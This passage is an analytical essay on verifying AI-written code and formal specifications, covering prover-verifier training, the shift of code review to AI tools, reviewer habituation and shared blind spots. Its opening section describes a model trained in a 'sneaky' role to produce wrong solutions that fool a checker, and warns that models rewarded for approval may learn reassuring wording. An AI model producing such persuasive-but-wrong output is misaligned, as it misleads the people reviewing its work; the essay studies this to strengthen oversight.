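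Training might do more than instructions to make specifications easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied the effect of training using school mathematics problems. They first found that training a model only to reach the right answer made its solutions harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

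The researchers then trained a large model together with a small one that judged whether each solution was correct. In some rounds, they rewarded the large model for correct solutions that the small model accepted. In others, they gave it a "sneaky" role and rewarded it for wrong solutions that the small model accepted. The small model gradually became harder to fool, and people became more accurate at checking the honest solutions, although the researchers had not trained the large model on human judgements. However, the large model's accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for right answers alone.

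People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on. A model can learn to win a reader's approval as well as to write clearly. In the experiment, the problems had known answers, which made it possible to distinguish these two skills. A specification has no known answer to check it against, because only the people who want the program know what it should do. If developers rewarded a model whenever a reviewer approved its specification, it might learn to choose reassuring names and write smooth English summaries. Automatic tests like Sergey's could supply part of a better reward, since a specification that accepts a wrong result fails them regardless of its summary.

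AI agents could make their specifications easier to check without new training. For each theorem, an agent could supply an input that satisfies the preconditions, to show that the theorem isn't vacuous. It could also supply a few wrong results, such as the empty list for the input 3, 1, 2, with proofs that the specification rejects them. The proof checker would confirm these claims, so the reviewer wouldn't have to trust the agent. But an agent that has overlooked a requirement will probably also overlook the example that would reveal it, so at least some of the examples should come from someone else.

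## Does the reviewing pass to AI?

A reviewer who needs weeks to read a specification, and may still miss its faults, has an obvious way out. She can ask another AI system whether the specification is right. The fear that AI systems will end up checking each other's work rests on an argument like this:

1. AI systems write more code than people can read.
2. If the code comes with proofs, people can't read those either, and they find the specifications hard.
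3. Reviewers therefore ask an AI system to explain the specification and judge it.
4. That system has the same blind spots as the one that wrote the specification.
5. So if the specification is wrong, nothing independent of its author will reveal it.

The experiments on reading specifications support the second claim. Evidence on the others comes mostly from ordinary code without proofs.

### A company that doubled its output

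*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its developers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging makes it part of the program. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

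The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then about 90% of them had a label saying that AI had written them. Developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The company's total rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. AI tools did most of the extra reviewing:

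| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Since the total tripled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed must have risen about ninefold. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and silently approved about twice as many as before.

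This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. Developers were busier after merging AI-written changes, but no more likely to be fixing bugs than adding features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They can't rule out a slower one, because their measures miss any defect that nobody has noticed yet.

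The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. For a group the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

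### Do people approve code they haven't read?

Someone who approves code without commenting may still have read it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people read less carefully as they get used to AI-written code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

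Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. They argue that people who had good reason to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But a careful reader of better code would also find less to comment on. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without an explicit review. None of these studies involved watching people read, so they can't show how much AI-written code people approve without reading it.

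There is also little direct evidence on whether reviewers defer to an AI system's opinion. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, summarise a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews changed where the developers looked. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. An AI review can therefore influence what a person examines even if she makes up her own mind about all of it, much as the agents in the Signal project influenced what people looked at again.

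Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rates the evidence that it occurs under time pressure as strong, but that evidence comes from pathology, not software. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that developers may accept an AI-written description of a change without checking it, and that a mistake in the description could mislead every later stage of the review. This is plausible, but the paper describes it as a risk of its own proposed system and hasn't measured it.

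People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore AI reviews. The developer Nolan Lawson runs three AI agents over his code and says in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now* (2026) that they will find as many bugs as he asks for. Each report requires him to think through intricate parts of the system, which leaves him mentally exhausted, and he imagines that many of his peers have stopped paying attention to AI reviews.

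### What AI reviewers find

If reviewing passes to AI, the result depends on how good AI reviewers are. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 past changes to 98 public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

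The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards. The second figure is more impressive because human reviewers had missed those bugs. On private code from a large company, scores dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Some agents also relied on misleading descriptions or comments in the code. The benchmark includes only bugs that people eventually found, so it can't measure how many bugs both people and AI miss.

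Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs is a better guide to what AI reviewers lack. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. The search function that returns any matching position instead of the first one has such a bug. The function never crashes, and a reviewer who sees only the code has no reason to object. Once she knows it should return the first position, she can test it on a list with repeated numbers.

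According to Help Net Security, the bugs came from the database SQLite and three libraries for images and compression. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty source code and had to supply an input that made the faulty and repaired versions give different results. It had three runs per bug and up to 1,000 inputs per run. Comparing the two versions' results showed whether it had succeeded, so scoring needed no AI judge. As mentioned earlier, the model's code review found 11 bugs when it had to work out the rules itself and 20 when the researchers supplied them.

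So for nine more of the bugs, the model could find a failing input by reasoning but hadn't worked out what to look for. That suggests a correct rule from a person can help a lot, even when the reviewer reads code faster and more patiently than that person does.

Newer models need less help. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of these finds came from memory, but of the nine bugs that no model recognised, the models still found zero, one and five respectively.

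The jump from 11 to 20 is weaker evidence about formal specifications than it might seem. The researchers knew which rule mattered because somebody had already found and fixed the bug. A team writing a specification has to think of the rule beforehand, among dozens of others that the code follows. Every rule in the test was also correct, so the test didn't show whether the model would flag a false or incomplete one, as a reviewer of AI-written specifications needs it to. The test had no human reviewers for comparison, and it didn't penalize wrong guesses.

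Tests written by people can serve the same purpose as a rule. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes an experiment at Northwestern University in which AI agents repaired 112 security bugs. The newest Claude model tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but its repairs passed the tests that the project's developers had written for the fix only about 61% of the time. One repair to the language PHP threw an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which prevented the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. The repair passed all of PHP's existing tests. Only the test written for the real fix exposed the problem, and here too, the people who wrote that test already knew about the bug.

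### Do the author and the judge share blind spots?

In an experiment described in Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five leading AI models wrote code for ten situations in which software often fails in use, then reviewed their own work. Across more than 3,000 trials, they caught the critical problem 13% of the time.

One task was to write a function that contacts another company's server and tries again after a failure. The models made it wait one second before the first retry, then two, then four. The waits are the same on every client computer, so after an outage thousands can retry at the same moment and overload the server again. The models reviewed this code and called its logic sound. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used it at once, they all explained the problem and recommended adding a random delay.

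This is one blogger's experiment, and a question about 1,000 clients gives away much of the answer. But its result agrees with Anthropic's. In both cases the models had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it until someone gave them a hint.

GPT-5.3-Codex approved about a quarter of its own faulty Verus specifications, but this doesn't show that an author and its judge share blind spots. Another model might have approved just as many, or different ones. To find out, researchers would have to compare how well a model reviews its own work with how well a different model reviews the same work.

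Suppose two AI judges each miss 26% of faulty specifications. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about 7% will get past both. If they always miss the same ones, the second judge will catch nothing the first missed. The real figure is probably in between, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. They also read the same request, so if a manager forgets to say that refunds must never exceed the original payment, all of them may leave that rule out.

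Adding reviewers may not be the best use of the money either. In tests by Yang and colleagues, having several agents review a change improved bug detection by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. Instructions that encouraged a single agent to explore the project improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more. A second model from a different company is still worth having for important specifications, but it will probably help more if its job differs from the first model's, such as looking for a wrong result that the specification accepts.

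### Bug reports or proofs?

Alperen Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says he feels fairly confident when someone claims to have found a bug, but not when someone claims to have verified a system. A bug report names an input and a wrong result, so anyone can check it by running the program. A claim of verification covers all inputs, and most people can't check the definitions, the formal model or the prover for mistakes that could undermine it.

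He also argues that the old reasons for trusting such claims are disappearing. People trusted the microkernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert because other experts had reviewed them and built on them for years, and even these had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, and no community of experts can examine that much. He is still very optimistic about formal verification, but he wants people to stop calling whole programs verified and to name the properties they have proved and the assumptions the proofs rely on.

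A single bug report is easy to check, but AI systems can produce thousands. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects by May 2026. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%, though these were probably not a random selection. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. Anthropic used three experts to review another set of AI-found bugs, which took an average of an hour per bug. At an hour each, the remaining possible flaws would take one person more than ten working years to review.

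Judging how much a bug mattered was also harder than telling whether it was real. Of the 27 flaws with an official identification number, the model had rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating. In one case, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal password. A program's maintainers know such things, but an outsider would find them difficult to work out from the code.

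Bug reports also can't show that no bugs remain. Confirming and repairing a thousand bugs doesn't prove that a bank's program never charges a customer twice. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, proposes machine-checked proofs for this purpose. In Ben Lorica's interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), he says that people need to trust only the kernel, and that two of Lean's checkers now come with proofs of their own correctness.

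Keles and de Moura disagree less than the title of Keles's post suggests. Keles accepts that the proofs need no outside review, and de Moura's interview also covers what its outline calls "requirement gaps" and "model gaps". De Moura has the better answer on who can be trusted to write a proof, but Keles is right that people have no equally good way to check definitions.

His own standard partly solves the problem. When a testing tool reports that a specification accepts -2 as a position in a list, it is reporting a bug in the specification, and someone who can't read Lean can judge that report.

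### A checker is not another AI judge

The feared sequence is easier to assess if "AI does the reviewing" excludes the work of proof checkers. Lean's kernel follows fixed, public rules. It always gives the same answer for the same file, and a reassuring comment in the file doesn't change that answer. When somebody finds a bug in the kernel, as in July 2026, the developers can fix it for all users at once. An AI judge may give a different answer tomorrow or if somebody rewords the question, and it has no list of rules that outsiders could inspect.

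Checkers do have faults, and AI reviewers are good at finding them. In the same project as the test on 21 bugs, Anthropic's researchers found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether certain small programs can safely run in the kernel. They also found that the Rust compiler could accept code that accessed freed memory, even though none of it was marked `unsafe`. Nobody had to trust the AI's judgement on these findings, because a program that the checker wrongly accepts is evidence of the fault.

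AI systems can help with specifications in a similar way, by proposing things for a deterministic program to test. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a tool called CODE-AUGUR, in which an AI system infers the rules a program should obey and adds them to the code as assertions. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that break them. On two collections of known bugs, CODE-AUGUR found between 34% and 370% more bugs than competing AI agents. When the fuzzer breaks an assertion, either the program or the assertion is wrong, and somebody can check the input to see which. If an assertion is too weak, however, the fuzzer finds nothing and nobody learns that the assertion was weak.

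The last claim in the argument, that nothing independent will reveal a wrong specification, is therefore too strong. Even if only an AI system reads a specification, a machine or a person can still check its objections, provided that the AI has to support them with specific cases. Its approvals are harder to check, because no single case shows that a specification is complete.

### The alternative is unverified code

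For many teams, the realistic alternative to verified code that nobody reads is unverified code that AI systems both write and review. Critics of unread verified code often assume the alternative is careful human review, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, only about a fifth of pull requests still received a written comment from a person.

Suppose an AI system writes a billing program that charges some customers twice. If the code is unverified, an AI reviewer or a test has to catch the mistake. If the specification says that no customer pays twice for the same order, the proof fails and the mistake can't get through. If the specification leaves this out, the proof succeeds, and an AI reviewer or a test still has to catch the mistake. So at worst, the team is where it would have been without the proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a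 much larger scale* (2026) reports that its proofs about 123 libraries exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, even though the theorems guaranteed little more than that a program wouldn't crash.

This comparison assumes that the team reviews and tests verified code as thoroughly as unverified code. If people skip the tests or approve the change without looking because the code is called "verified", a weak specification can leave them worse off than no specification. Kleppmann's prediction that nobody would need to look at the code carries this risk, unless somebody has read the specification well. The time spent on proofs could also have gone into other checks. For a web page whose layout changes every week, writing better tests would probably be a better use of that time.

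### Samples, and people to read them

A team that can't read every specification can still read some of them thoroughly. Suppose a share *p* of all specifications is faulty and an auditor recognises a faulty one with probability *d*. The chance that she finds nothing wrong in *n* randomly chosen specifications is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. If she never misses a fault and 5% of the specifications are faulty, she has just under a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 60. A sample of 60 found clean by such an auditor is therefore good evidence that fewer than 5% are faulty.

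If she misses half of the faults, as the Python programmers who judged assertions did, the same clean sample is good evidence only that fewer than 10% are faulty. Either figure may be acceptable for an internal report generator, but not for a library that encrypts messages, where one bad definition could affect every user. People should read the central definitions and main theorems of such a library in full and sample only the rest.

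The sample has to be random, because an AI agent wouldn't pick out the faults it had overlooked. A team can also add some specifications with deliberate faults, to see how many its reviewers and AI judges miss and to give reviewers a reason to stay alert when real faults are rare. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person.

All of this still requires people who can read specifications. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* draws on a 1983 argument about factories, that operators lose skills when machines do the routine work and then lack them when something goes wrong. The paper applies this to code review only as an analogy. But people who never write or read specifications are unlikely to get good at finding faults in them, and a team that leaves the easy specifications to AI also takes away what beginners would practise on.

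The shortage is less severe if the work can be divided. A payments team may have only one person who reads Lean, but several who know that a refund can't exceed the original payment. If tools turn a specification into questions about individual refunds, these colleagues can answer them without learning formal logic. The Lean expert can then spend her time checking the definitions and whether the questions cover the right cases.
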